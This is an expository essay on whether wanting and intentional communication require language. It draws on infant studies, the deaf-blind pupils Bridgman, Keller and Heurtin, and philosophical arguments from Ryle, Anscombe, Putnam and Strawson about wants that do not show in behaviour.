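# Whether intentional communication and wanting require language

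## What wanting, demanding and having a language are

Philosophers ask whether a being without language can want anything, and whether it can mean to let others know what it wants. Since the nineteenth century, teachers and psychologists have tried to answer these questions with evidence, most of it from infants and from children who could neither see nor hear. A further question is whether a being can want something without anyone else being able to detect it.

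Four examples from early childhood illustrate most of the distinctions this subject requires. A hungry newborn cries, a ten-month-old reaches for a biscuit, a one-year-old looks from the biscuit to her father and fusses until he passes it, and a two-year-old says "biscuit". Saying that the newborn, and perhaps the ten-month-old, is asking for food assumes what is in dispute, although parents do describe all four children this way.

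### Needs, wants and signals

The newborn has a bodily need for milk, whether or not anything in her is directed at getting it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, analyses a need as a way in which the quality of one's life depends on something, which roughly means that life would go worse without it. That can be true of someone who has no attitude to the thing. Smith (2009), in *What's the difference between wants and needs?*, gives the case of a child who needs zinc in her diet but does not want it, because she has never thought about zinc. People can also want things they don't need, as the ten-month-old may when reaching for the biscuit on a full stomach.

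A want is a state directed at something. The being is disposed to pursue that thing, and getting it would satisfy the want. The disposition to pursue comes from the most widely held theory of desire, though rival theories replace it with pleasure or the appearance of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates satisfaction with Nora, who desires tea. There is normally an answer to whether owning a cup of tea would satisfy her or she must drink it, and whether it must be soon or just some day. The entry argues that the same is true of an owl that desires a vole. The owl presumably wants to eat the vole in the near future, though it has no words for any of the alternatives.

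Feeding stops a newborn's crying, but that is weak evidence that she wanted milk, since relief is not the same as getting what one wanted. A person whose headache comes from dehydration may feel better after a drink without having wanted water. Better evidence would be behaviour that varies with what the baby lacks, but her cries, at least, seem to vary very little with it. Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023), in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, recorded 24 babies at home between the ages of 15 days and three and a half months. They cut the recordings into 39,201 cries and labelled each one as hunger, isolation or discomfort, according to which parental action had ended the crying. A machine-learning classifier using ten acoustic measures picked the right label 36% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Adult listeners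 who had practised on the same baby's cries managed about 35%, and parents did no better than other listeners.

These were short single cries without context, and the recordings held too few cries of pain to study. A mother who knows when her baby last ate has more information. But the result fits the view that a cry is a sign of how distressed a baby is and a poor guide to what would help. It does not settle whether the baby wants milk, because a baby might want milk and cry exactly as she would from loneliness.

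Other behaviour gives a better reason to credit newborns with something like a want. *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* (Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl, 2015) reviews experiments in which newborns could switch on a recording by the way they sucked on a pacifier. The babies changed their sucking to hear their mother reading or talking. They seem to have been pursuing a particular thing, though a sceptic could put this down to simple learning from reward. In their own experiment, Moon and her co-workers used recordings of only the word "baby". The 36 newborns who could switch the recordings on sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mother's voice and 27.0 times for a stranger's, a difference well within chance. Yet earlier recordings of brain activity had shown that newborns' brains respond differently to that word in the two voices. The babies apparently recognised their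 mother's voice but did not care enough about so small a sample to work for it, so recognising something familiar is not enough to count as wanting it.

A signal is any behaviour from which others can learn something, whether or not whoever produces it intends this. The cry is a signal, and so is the ten-month-old's reach, because a father who sees it learns that she is after the biscuit. She might reach the same way in an empty room, however. An intentional signal is one that a being produces to affect a particular other. *Before L1* (Liszkowski, 2008) suggests that infants' reaching is a request that develops out of shortened attempts to grasp. The same arm movement could therefore be an attempt to take the biscuit or an appeal to someone to hand it over.

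The one-year-old looks to the person who can help and keeps signalling until he does. Psychologists use these behaviours, among other signs, to identify intentional signals. Her signal is also a demand, which is an intentional signal meant to get someone else to do or give something. Developmental psychologists call this an imperative, and "demand" here does not imply rudeness. Morgenstern (2015), in *Intentionality in Language and Communication, Emergence of*, describes a similar case in which an infant who cannot reach a ball looks at it, points to it and pulls an adult's sleeve.

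A demand can be for an action rather than an object. In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) report parents' observations of three infants aged 11 to 14 months. The infants pointed at a window when they wanted someone to open it, at a glass when they wanted someone to fill it, and sometimes to the place where they wanted an adult to put them. Not every intentional signal is a demand, however. The infants also pointed at the door through which their father was about to leave, although there was nothing for anyone to fetch.

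People who communicate usually also intend their audience to recognise what they are trying to convey. This further aim is called a communicative intention. Tomasello and colleagues borrow the example of a dinner guest who would like more wine but thinks it impolite to ask, so he puts his empty glass where the host will notice it. He wants the host to see the glass and fill it, but he does not want the host to realise that he arranged this. The guest has made a sly sort of demand without a communicative intention. Developmental psychologists disagree about whether a one-year-old who wants her father to pass the biscuit also wants him to understand that she is asking.

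The two-year-old has a word, a sign she shares with other English speakers, but she may want the same thing the ten-month-old wanted.

### Three separate questions

Whether wanting needs language, whether intending to communicate needs language, and whether a want must be detectable from outside are three separate questions. They are easy to confuse because an articulate adult who wants something can generally say so, and others then know.

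The owl is a fair example of wanting without language, but it is not evidence that owls mean to communicate, since an owl hunting a vole has nobody to inform. The dinner guest can speak but keeps his want to himself, so having a language does not make a being's wants detectable. Everyone in the room can tell what the ten-month-old wants, even though she has no words. Proof that every want must be shown somehow would still not tell us whether wanting needs language, because a person might show a want by reaching for something.

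Making a demand involves wanting something. A child who fusses in order to make her father act wants him to act. If she can do that without language, she can want without language, which is why evidence about demands is so important in arguments about wanting. The reverse does not follow, because a child who makes no demands may still want a good deal.

A hidden want, one that observers do not detect, can be hidden in different ways. It may be unnoticed, as when the child reaches while her father has his back turned. It may be unexpressed, so that nothing in her behaviour shows it, although a better test might find it. Or it may be undetectable in principle, so that no observation of her body or brain would reveal it, however good the instruments.

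People often have wants that they don't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants a new pair of skates for two or three months but doesn't think about them for most of that time. A being can also be disposed to pursue something but be prevented by sleep, drugs or paralysis. The philosopher Galen Strawson raises a harder case. He holds that there could be creatures that feel pleasure at some things and displeasure at others but have no disposition to act. Some people with neurological injuries might be such creatures. Strawson would say that these creatures have desires, but they have none if wanting something requires being disposed to pursue it. Philosophers have not settled which description is right. If these creatures do have wants, those wants might still be detectable in principle, since an investigator might find traces of their pleasure in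 the brain.

### What "before language" can mean

A language is a shared system of conventional signs that people can combine to say new things. They may speak the signs, make them with their hands or feel them by touch. A deaf child who is fluent in a sign language but does not speak has a full language, so it is a mistake to use "before language" loosely to mean "before speech".

Morgenstern reviews studies of whether children grasp that another person can believe something false. Deaf children whose first language is a sign language do as well as hearing children of their age. Deaf children who did not have a sign language as their first language do much worse, and on some simpler tasks researchers have seen them fall behind as early as 18 months. Grouping these children by whether they can speak, rather than by whether they had a language early, would miss this difference. Morgenstern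 attributes the second group's poorer results mainly to the conversation they missed in their early years, but cautions that most evidence linking language to the understanding of other minds is correlational.

In a stricter sense, "before language" means before any conventional sign. Waving goodbye is a convention, and an infant may wave before she says a word. Pointing is less clearly a convention. Tomasello and colleagues observe that a point has no fixed meaning. If two people are walking and discussing the weather, and one suddenly points at a bicycle, the other will be baffled unless something they both know explains why. A one-year-old can therefore point at a biscuit, and get it, without having any sign that means "biscuit".

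Home sign blurs this boundary. A home sign is a gesture that a child without access to a shared language invents within the family. Liszkowski cites deaf people who grew up without a spoken or signed language and communicate successfully in this way. Once the family understands a gesture, it is a convention of a kind among four or five people. Anyone who claims that wanting requires language has to say whether such conventions are enough to count as one.

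The phrase can also mean before grammar. The two-year-old who says "biscuit" has a conventional sign, but if she has only single words, she cannot yet combine them to say something new. This matters because most theories take a desire to be for a state of affairs, which English expresses with a whole clause, as in "Nora desires *that she drink some tea*." If having such a desire required the ability to form such a clause, a child with only single words would not yet want anything. The owl example gives a reason to doubt this requirement, since an observer can use a clause to say exactly what would satisfy the owl without implying that the owl has clauses.

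### Why the evidence comes from infants and deaf-blind children

Every infant begins without language in any of these senses, and most acquire one within a few years. A researcher can therefore watch the same child try to get a biscuit before and after she learns the word for it. Researchers can seldom make that comparison in other animals.

Infants cannot report what they want or mean. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues could not ask a baby why she was crying, so they inferred the cause from what made her stop. The parents' own opinion of the cause agreed with this in 75% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same parents supplied both the opinion and the remedy. Morgenstern raises the more general worry that parents may see a purpose in a movement or a shift of gaze that had none, and supply all the meaning in the exchange themselves. This error may even help the child, since she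 can gradually come to mean things when her parents treat her as if she already does, but it makes parents less reliable judges of when that change happened. Experiments avoid some of these problems but have others. To obtain sixty usable sessions with newborns, Moon and colleagues had to discard the data of another 29, in 18 cases because the baby became drowsy.

Deaf-blind children seemed to offer evidence about wanting without language that infants could not provide. A child who can neither see nor hear receives no speech or visible signs, and may reach school age without a shared language. By then she is stronger than any infant and has a better memory. If a teacher gives her a language through touch, she may be able to say what she wanted before she learned it, whereas hearing children have forgotten by the time they can answer such a question.

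But many of these pupils had not always been without language. Congenital deaf-blindness means severe loss of both sight and hearing from birth or before the child acquired language, and several of the best-known cases do not fit this definition well. Helen Keller, the most famous, lost both senses to an illness at nineteen months, when many children say a few words and understand more. What such a child wanted or demanded in the years before her teacher arrived may have depended partly on a language she had begun to learn and then lost.

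## What deaf-blind and deaf pupils showed and remembered, 1837 to 1910

Three deaf-blind girls are often cited in arguments about wanting without language. Laura Bridgman, a farmer's daughter from New Hampshire, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at two, and her teaching began in 1837, when she was seven. Helen Keller, who grew up in Alabama, lost hers at nineteen months and was six when her teaching began in 1887. Marie Heurtin, from western France, was deaf-blind from birth and was nine when her teaching began in 1895.

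### Signs before the first lesson

Samuel Gridley Howe, a doctor who ran a school for the blind in Boston, took Bridgman in as a pupil and published yearly reports on her. He wrote that she had followed her mother around the house, feeling what her mother's hands were doing and copying it, until she could knit and sew a little. Her family had few ways of telling her anything. They pushed her to make her go and drew her towards them to make her come. They patted her on the head to show approval and on the back to show disapproval. Howe noted that she had already started a sign language of her own. He considered building on it, but decided to teach her English words instead.

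Howe began by pasting labels in raised letters on spoons, keys and other household things. Bridgman learned to put loose labels on the right objects, and Howe rewarded her with a pat on the head. He compared this stage to teaching tricks to a clever dog, and reported that real understanding came later, in a flash. Alexander Meshcheryakov, who taught deaf-blind children in the Soviet Union, disputes in *Awakening to Life* (1974) that her understanding came suddenly. He argues that Howe's practical work contradicted the story of sudden illumination that Howe told in company. Either way, Bridgman had made signs of her own before she understood words.

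She may have owed those signs to her first two years, when she could still see gestures and hear speech. *The Genesis of Ideas In the Blind Deaf Mute*, an 1883 article, says that unconscious memories of those years matter enormously to a deaf-blind child's later ideas. It reports finding no authentic case of a person born deaf and blind who had reached a high level of intellectual development.

James Mitchell, a Scottish boy born in 1795, was deaf from birth and could see little more than light. He never learned to read, write or speak any language, although educated people looked after him and philosophers visited him. He still taught the people around him a limited set of signs. He had no early speech to remember, so his signs could not have depended on it, though his limited sight may have helped him.

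Meshcheryakov's general claim that deaf-blind children used no signs before instruction does not fit the cases of Mitchell, Bridgman or Keller. He has better grounds for complaining that most writers on the subject took little interest in what the children were like before their lessons. William Wade, an American who described 83 deaf-blind children, called the untaught ones mobile vegetables, so he is unlikely to have looked hard for their signs.

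### Heurtin's pocket knife

Heurtin is the better test of whether early memories are necessary, since she had no sights or sounds to remember. By the time she was nine, a school for deaf children and a school for blind children had both removed her. Meshcheryakov repeats a description of her behaving "like a wild animal" and reports that a mental hospital kept her in an isolation ward as an idiot. She then went to a convent school at Larnay, near Poitiers, where Sister Sainte-Marguerite taught her. Louis Arnould, a French professor, told her story in *Âmes en prison* ("Imprisoned Souls").

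According to Arnould, Heurtin had brought a small pocket knife from home and was very fond of it. When the nun took it away, the girl became angry. The nun gave it back for a moment and laid one of the girl's hands across the other as if to cut it, which was the deaf pupils' sign for a knife. Then she took the knife away again. The girl was furious but eventually made the cutting movement herself, and the nun returned the knife at once.

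For this to work, Heurtin must already have cared about the knife, or she would have had no reason to do anything when the nun took it. The knife met no bodily need, so hunger or cold cannot explain her reaction. She must also have kept the knife in mind in some way after it was gone. A sighted child can keep watching the pocket where a toy was put, but a deaf-blind child loses almost all contact with an object once it leaves her hands.

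Heurtin also had to connect her hand movement with the knife's return. Ordinary learning from reward may have been enough for that, as it could be for newborns who suck differently to hear their mothers. Howe's comparison with a clever dog applies here too. On the first occasion, she may have found that a certain movement brought the knife back, without meaning to affect the nun. Her cutting movement would then have been a signal but not yet a demand. Better evidence of a demand would be that she made the sign when she could feel somebody near her but seldom when alone, or that she took hold of the nun's hands and repeated it when nothing happened.

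She probably wanted the knife itself, since she had brought it from home and was fond of it before the nun touched it. But she might instead have been angry that an adult had snatched something from her, as children often are. Giving her a different object of about the same size, such as a spoon, would have been a good test. If the spoon had calmed her just as well, the case that she wanted the knife in particular would be weak.

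On that reading, Heurtin wanted the knife before she learned the sign, and the nun used that want to teach her a way of asking for it. One sign is not a language, even if other people share it, because there is nothing to combine it with. Heurtin therefore wanted the knife when she had no language and no memory of an earlier one to draw on.

### What Keller did and what she later said about it

Keller's family had not taught her any language by touch before Anne Sullivan arrived in March 1887, but she had many home signs. In her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalls asking for bread by imitating the cutting and buttering of slices. To ask for ice-cream, she imitated working the freezer handle and shivered. She pulled people to make them come and pushed them to make them go. She also still made a sound something like "wah-wah" for water, which remained from the speech she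 had begun to learn as a baby.

Keller could use her bread sign to ask for bread when there was none in the room, whereas a child can reach only for something she has located. To understand it, her mother had to recognise that Keller's movements resembled her own at the table. Keller wrote this description about fifteen years after the events, and her family had surely told her stories about them.

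Sullivan's letters were written closer to the events. Three days after arriving, she described how Keller had taken her bag, tried to open it and felt for a keyhole. When Keller found one, she turned to Sullivan, made the movement of turning a key, and pointed to the bag. This looks like a demand, because Keller addressed a particular person and indicated both the object and what she wanted done to it. Sullivan then let her know, with nods and Keller's own sign for eating, that there were sweets in a trunk in the hall. Keller ran downstairs and told her mother so in emphatic signs. This second message was apparently meant to inform, since Sullivan had the trunk and the mother had nothing to hand over.

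Some of Keller's signs were for qualities. When Sullivan gave her a large woollen ball and a bullet, Keller pinched a tiny fold of skin on one hand, her usual sign for small, and then spread both hands over the ball, her usual sign for large. Sullivan simply replaced these signs with the spelled words. Someone who counts a family's home signs as a rudimentary language will therefore deny that Keller shows much about wanting without language. But her signs at least did not come from any language the adults around her used, and she needed something to express before she had a reason to invent a way to express it.

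Yet Keller later wrote, in *The World I Live In* (1908), that before her teacher came she had "neither will nor intellect", and that a blind natural impetus carried her along. She said she had not known that she lived or acted or desired. Philosophers who think that a mind depends on language can readily cite this testimony, because it comes from someone who had lived both without language and with it.

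But in the next lines she says that she had a mind which caused her to feel anger, satisfaction and desire. She describes wanting ice-cream and acting on that want. She had a delicious taste on her tongue and felt the turning of the freezer in her hand, then made the sign, and her mother understood. "I 'thought' and desired in my fingers," she wrote.

Much of the conflict goes away if Keller means that she had desires but did not know about them. The American psychologist William James argued for a similar distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Many philosophers of his time held that a mind cannot know an object without distinguishing itself from that object. James called this a wanton assumption. He wrote that one might as well say nobody can dream without dreaming that he dreams. By the same reasoning, a child can want ice-cream without thinking of herself as someone who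 wants it. This reading fits well with Keller's dating of the start of her thinking to when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me".

Keller's word "will" is probably also misleading. A few lines later she names freedom of will, "or choice", and rationality as the two faculties that must open before someone can become a person. These are also the two human faculties in the theology of Emanuel Swedenborg, whose religion she had adopted. If by "will" she meant choosing freely after thought, a six-year-old could lack it and still want bread.

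Some of Keller's statements cannot be reconciled in this way. She claims to have lived without anticipation and never to have chosen anything beforehand. Yet she describes tasting ice-cream on her tongue before anyone had made any, which is surely a kind of anticipation, and she had separate signs for ice-cream and bread, so she could indicate which she wanted. Her stories also describe a child with purposes. In *The World I Live In*, she wakes from a dream in which she smelt bananas and goes to the sideboard to look for them before she is dressed. In the autobiography, she locks her mother in the pantry and sits outside laughing as she feels the banging on the door.

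Her grounds for the stronger claims are weak too. She says she can remember not thinking because she has a memory of touch, and in that memory she never wrinkled her forehead as people do when they think. She recalls no start of the body or heartbeat that went with loving anyone, either, but a child who thought without frowning would have the same memories. Elsewhere in *The World I Live In* she writes that she knows what really happened in those years only through the parents and friends who watched her, which is hard to reconcile with remembering it by touch. She also warns that impressions change unnoticed, so what people suppose they thought as children may be quite different from what they experienced.

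Keller also had a ready-made story to fit into. Newspapers and psychologists liked to describe the education of deaf-blind children as the awakening of a soul, a story that is more striking the less mental life the child seems to have had before the teacher came. In Keller's case, they placed the awakening at a water pump, when she grasped that the letters Sullivan was spelling into her hand named the water she was feeling. Meshcheryakov argues that Sullivan's own notes show a much more gradual development. He had a rival theory to defend, that children acquire human minds by learning to use objects with other people, but his criticism doesn't depend on it.

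One remark in the 1908 book conflicts with that story. Keller says she noticed no change in her mind when Sullivan began teaching her. The finger movements merely gave her "keen delight in obtaining more easily what I wanted". She writes that she thought only of objects she wanted, so spelling was like the sign for the ice-cream freezer on a larger scale. If that is right, her first words served wants she already had and changed only how easily she could get other people to meet them.

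### Deaf men who remembered wondering

Teachers of deaf children had long been interested in how their pupils had thought before they were taught. Harvey Peet, president of the New York institution for deaf pupils, published *Notions of the deaf and dumb before instruction* (Peet, 1855), which gave particular attention to religious ideas. Educators wanted to know whether an untaught child could arrive at the idea of God. Many expected very little. *On Thought without Words, and the Relation of Words to Thought*, a nineteenth-century essay, claims that the deaf person sees everything and understands nothing. It grants that untaught deaf people invent a few signs, but calls these too simple to express anything abstract.

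Melville Ballard, who lost his hearing in infancy and started school at nearly eleven, remembered otherwise. He later taught at the college for deaf students in Washington, and James reprinted several pages of his recollections in *The Principles of Psychology*. Before he went to school, Ballard could exchange thoughts with his parents and brothers in gestures and pantomime, mostly about daily life at home. When he was about eight, he began to ask himself how the world had come into being, while riding with his father on business.

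He recalled passing a very large old stump and wondering whether the first man could have risen out of it. He dismissed the idea as absurd, since the stump was only what remained of a great tree, and the tree must have grown from something. He thought that the sun went into a hole in the west and travelled back through a great tube inside the earth. When his mother pointed to the sky with a solemn face, he questioned her about the being up there, and gave up in sorrow when she could not answer. The subject came to frighten him. He put it aside with relief, but kept returning to it because he could not resist the desire to know the truth.

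If Ballard's memory is accurate, a child without language can want much more than food and favourite objects. He wanted an answer to a question, pursued it for years, and rejected answers that did not satisfy him. His case would then count against any theory that allows a languageless child to want ice-cream but nothing more abstract.

James thought the case showed that thought without language was "perfectly possible". He argued that the material a person thinks in hardly matters. If two people start from the same experience and reach the same practical conclusion, one through words and the other through pictures or remembered touch, they can reasonably be said to have had substantially the same thought. The important things on this view are where the thinking leads and the feeling of how one step bears on the next, and James believed that people can have that feeling without words.

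Two years later he published a second case in "Thought Before Language: A Deaf-Mute's Recollections" (1892). Theophilus d'Estrella had grown up deaf in San Francisco, started school at nine, and later taught at the California school for deaf children. He told James that he used to think in pictures and home signs. He had believed that the moon was a goddess and the sea was the urine of a great sea-god. James found moral reflection in the narrative as well as these explanations of nature. He pointed out that d'Estrella surely had no gestures for the causal and logical relations in his reasoning about the moon, and concluded that d'Estrella had done quite subtle abstract thinking before he could express it to others.

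That conclusion is narrower than the title of James's article. Both boys could see, watched other people's gestures for years, and used signs at home. Their memories are therefore evidence about whether a child's thoughts can go beyond the signs he has, but much weaker evidence about what a child with no signs at all could think or want.

### Translating a wordless memory

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed Ballard's case in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He quotes the sentence about the rides and imagines asking Ballard whether he is sure he has correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. Wittgenstein doesn't accuse Ballard of lying, and says he doesn't even know whether to call the memory mistaken. He finds these recollections a strange phenomenon of memory and doesn't know what one can conclude from them about Ballard's past.

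Ballard's English question, "How came the world into being?", is harder to check than an ordinary memory, even in principle. If a man recalls that his childhood home had a green door, an old photograph may show that it was blue. Ballard may have asked himself exactly that question at eight, or he may have felt a vague awe at the landscape that became a question only once he had learned to ask questions. It is not obvious what fact about Ballard at that age would make the first description right and the second wrong.

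James had made part of this objection himself. In the same chapter of the *Principles*, he wrote that memory can seldom reproduce a past thought accurately, and that the best way to try is to repeat the sentence in which one had it. He admitted that introspection cannot accurately reproduce a thought that had no sentence. He seems not to have noticed how badly this conflicts with his use of Ballard a few pages earlier.

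Ballard's account partly withstands the doubt. His reason for rejecting the stump helps show what he was asking, because someone who merely felt awe would have no reason to find that answer inadequate. But the stump comes from the same memory as the question. His mother provides a little independent support. When an uncle died, Ballard thought the dead man looked asleep and asked her about it. She later told him that she had tried to explain that the uncle would wake in the far future. She was also relying on memory, but she had language at the time and had taken part in the exchange.

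Wittgenstein's doubt has less force against Keller's gesture for ice-cream. Translating the gesture as "I want ice-cream" does not depend on her memory of the taste. Her mother saw the gesture and could find out whether the child wanted ice-cream. Because a want of this kind is connected to what people do, others can be wrong about it and discover that they were. Private wondering about the origin of the world has hardly any such connection, except when it leads to questions to a mother or a brother.

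Recollections that pupils wrote after learning a language are therefore fair evidence of particular events, especially when a relative remembers the same event, and they can suggest what an observer should have looked for. They are much poorer evidence for general claims about what a child's mind contained or lacked. Someone who remembers no thoughts from the age of five may have had none, or may have had thoughts she could not later recall. Learning a language also exposed these pupils to many other influences, including religious instruction, family stories, and visitors' leading questions.

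A gesture recorded at the time avoids most of these problems, because the child doesn't have to translate anything or fit it into a later philosophy. The record can include where she was, whom she turned to, what she had just failed to do, and what happened when she got her way. Observers still make mistakes, and an eager teacher may see more purpose in a movement than there was. Sullivan was eager, and her letters reached the public only in 1903, in the same volume as her pupil's autobiography. But readers can separate her observations from her interpretation. She saw Keller struggle with the bag, find the keyhole, turn to her and mime turning a key. Sullivan supposed that Keller was hoping for sweets, because visitors had probably brought some in their bags before. The gesture is good evidence that Keller wanted the bag open, but what she hoped to find inside is uncertain.

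## Whether a want must show in behaviour, argued from 1949 to 2004

If Keller had sat still beside the bag, Sullivan would have had no reason to think she wanted it open. Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers came close to making the stronger claim that in such a case there would be no want at all. Later philosophers replied by imagining creatures that want things but never do anything about it.

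### Wants as tendencies to behave

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many mental words describe dispositions, as "brittle" does, and that people go wrong when they take mental words to name private events behind a person's behaviour. A glass that would shatter if struck is brittle even while it stands safely in a cupboard. On this approach, wanting to dig the garden means being disposed to fetch a spade when the rain stops and to be annoyed if a visitor keeps one indoors, so a man can want to dig even while he is asleep.

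Ryle thought a disposition could show in private thoughts as well as in visible behaviour. His vain man courts famous people and rejects criticism, but also has rosy daydreams about his own success. This is easy to forget because the later argument was mostly about visible behaviour.

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She meant trying by a creature that can perceive, so a plant growing towards a window does not count. But someone can want a thing without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. She is not trying to get one, but she would if it were more convenient. Examples like this lead back to the dispositional theory. In a more careful version of that theory, wanting something means being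 disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

Neither Ryle's view nor Anscombe's makes language necessary for wanting. A glass has dispositions, so having one cannot depend on words, and a ten-month-old who reaches for a biscuit is trying to get it. Anscombe held that animals, such as a cat stalking a bird, can have intentions even though they have no means of expressing them. Language does widen what a being can be disposed to do. Only someone who has learned the days of the week can try to get paid next Tuesday. The word "believes" in the more careful version could make language necessary, but only if belief itself depends on language, as Donald Davidson thought.

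Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the idea that desires are essentially motivational the main dogma of the subject. They complain that most philosophers since Hume have assumed it and few have defended it in detail. One objection is that someone can have a tendency to do something without wanting to do it. A woman who stutters, for example, tends to stutter but does not want to. *Thought experiments on desire* (2018), a blog commentary, discusses Radioman, an imaginary person who is disposed to turn on radios although he values neither doing so nor anything that results from it. If Radioman does not want to turn on radios, a tendency to act is not enough for a want. Hidden wants raise the opposite question of whether a being could want something without any such tendency.

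### Putnam's super-spartans

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) attacked logical behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior*. The doctrine originally held that any statement about a mind could be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. By the 1960s its defenders claimed only that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees some connection with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally wince or complain.

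Putnam thought that even this was wrong, and compared pain to a disease. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms until the virus was discovered, and then decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. "Polio" had meant whatever normally causes those symptoms. Pain, similarly, is what normally causes people to wince, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

He then imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not flinch or sweat, and if they mention being in agony, they do so in a pleasant voice. Their children might still cry, and a behaviourist could cite that as pain behaviour. Putnam therefore supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' ideals. Finally, he supposed that these people stop reporting pain and pretend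 not to know the word. They still feel pain, and one of them may think that he will scream if it goes on for another minute, and that this would disgrace his family. If the story makes sense, being in pain does not by itself imply any behaviour, because what a person does also depends on what else they believe and want.

A behaviourist will object that nobody could distinguish these people from people who really feel no pain. Putnam agrees that nobody could do so from behaviour alone, but replies that an investigator could also examine their brains. A characteristic spike of electrical activity would not be very convincing, since it might have a different cause in such unusual people. Putnam asks us to suppose that human brains give off waves which scientists can decode into coherent English, and that in ordinary people the decoded sentences match their thoughts. If the same method produced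 complaints of unbearable pain from a silent super-spartan, it would be ridiculous to attribute them to chance. Astronomers similarly conclude that there is cadmium in the sun without having a sample of the sun to heat.

Such evidence could still mislead. Putnam imagined scientists discovering a second kind of wave, which decodes into gloating about how thoroughly the first kind has fooled them. They would then have good reason to doubt their earlier conclusion, but that is an ordinary risk in science. Pain that investigators can discover by these means is detectable in principle, even though it is unexpressed.

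### From pain to wanting

Suppose Putnam's super-spartans, who hide their pain, also think it shameful to show that they want water. A thirsty woman among them walks past the well at her usual pace and politely declines when a stranger offers her a cup. It seems as natural to say that she wants water as to say that a super-spartan who hides pain still feels it, but the two cases differ in important ways.

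Pain is a feeling, so it is fairly easy to imagine it continuing without any of its effects. A want need not feel like anything. Ben, for example, seldom thought about the skates he wanted. If someone had no feelings about water and no tendency to drink it, it is hard to see what her wanting water would consist in.

The super-spartans' self-control is also something they want. The woman passes the well because she cares more about her reputation than about her thirst. Her thirst does not show because the stronger want governs what she does. Any particular want could be hidden in this way, but not all of a being's wants at once, because there would then be no want left to motivate the hiding. Putnam's example therefore cannot be a case of a creature whose wants never show.

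Ryle's followers can also say that the thirsty woman is disposed to drink, because she would drink if she moved to a country where nobody minded. Putnam considered a similar case, a super-spartan who converts to ordinary ways, begins to wince, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. He thought it absurd that our right to say the whole species feels pain should depend on whether this one man ever lived. This objection works against someone who requires actual behaviour, but not against Ryle. A glass that nobody ever drops is still brittle, and the woman can likewise be disposed to drink even if nobody in her community ever converts.

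Putnam's broader point does apply to wanting. He says in a note that we can't predict how a creature would behave from its preference for one thing over another unless we know its other preferences and beliefs. A baby who does not reach for a biscuit may want it but be afraid of the stranger holding the plate. No list of actions can define wanting a biscuit, and a single failure to reach is poor evidence that a baby doesn't want one.

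### The weather watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described the weather watchers, intelligent beings who are rooted to the surface of a planet and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, but their bodies cannot produce behaviour of any kind. They are "not even disposed to behave in any way", as Strawson writes in a passage quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). If one of them longed for sunshine all morning and was delighted when the clouds parted, it would be natural to say that it had wanted the sun to come out.

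Strawson thought that desire is much more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action. Part of his argument was that a state must involve consciousness to be about anything, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. In *Wanting and Affect*, the philosopher Neil Roughley accepts that the weather watchers example refutes the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's own view of desire. The two claims are separable, because the weather watchers could want sunshine even if their pleasure in it were only a normal effect of wanting it.

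Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker replied in 2017 that the weather watchers have no desires. On their account, nobody can want something while thinking that no possible act would help bring it about. A weather watcher that understands its situation thinks this about the sun. But many people also think this about things they seem to want very much. In *Whimsical Desires* (2007), Milligan mentions bereaved people, who want the dead person back and know that they can do nothing about it.

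Milligan admits that bereavement is an imperfect example, because grieving people are disposed to do all sorts of things, even if none of them would bring anyone back. He therefore offers another. A man's best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water, and the man wants this to be true for his friend's sake. Nothing he does could make it true, and he need not feel the frustration that might lead him to do something else. Döring and Eker could say that he merely hopes the theory is right. The disagreement is then partly about which states should be called desires. If wanting something means being disposed to pursue it, this man and the weather watchers have wishes rather than wants, but they still have states that their behaviour does not reveal.

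*On Desire 2018. Part 19* raises a different doubt, about whether we could have reason to believe in desires that never affect behaviour. Two forces that always cancelled each other exactly might exist, but nobody would have reason to believe in them, because we infer forces from their effects. The same may be true of these desires. This is a good reason to be cautious about attributing them, but it does not show that they are impossible. Putnam's argument also suggests how we might get evidence for them. If the weather watchers had brains very like ours, which did what ours do when we long for sunshine, it would be reasonable to conclude that they longed for it too.

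### When something blocks a disposition

Paralysed people are weaker counterexamples to Ryle than the weather watchers, even though they are real and the weather watchers are imaginary. A man paralysed by an injury may want a glass of water and be unable to reach for it, but he can still be disposed to reach. Milligan, who is on Strawson's side, accepts this and points out that having dispositions that do not lead to action is part of what makes paralysis so frustrating.

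Philosophers have independent reasons to think that something can block a disposition without removing it. In an example of C. B. Martin's, an electrical wire is connected to a device that detects when anything is about to touch it and instantly cuts the current. The wire is live, although it would not shock anyone who touched it. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, most philosophers take such counterexamples to refute the simple theory that having a disposition just means that one would do a certain thing in certain circumstances. This helps Ryle with the paralysed man, but a defender of dispositions then needs some other way to tell a blocked disposition from an absent one.

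Strawson rules out the same reply for the weather watchers, that they would move towards the sunshine if they had legs. The conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent, and the weather watchers, unlike the paralysed man, were never agents. Milligan says that he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone assembled it into him.

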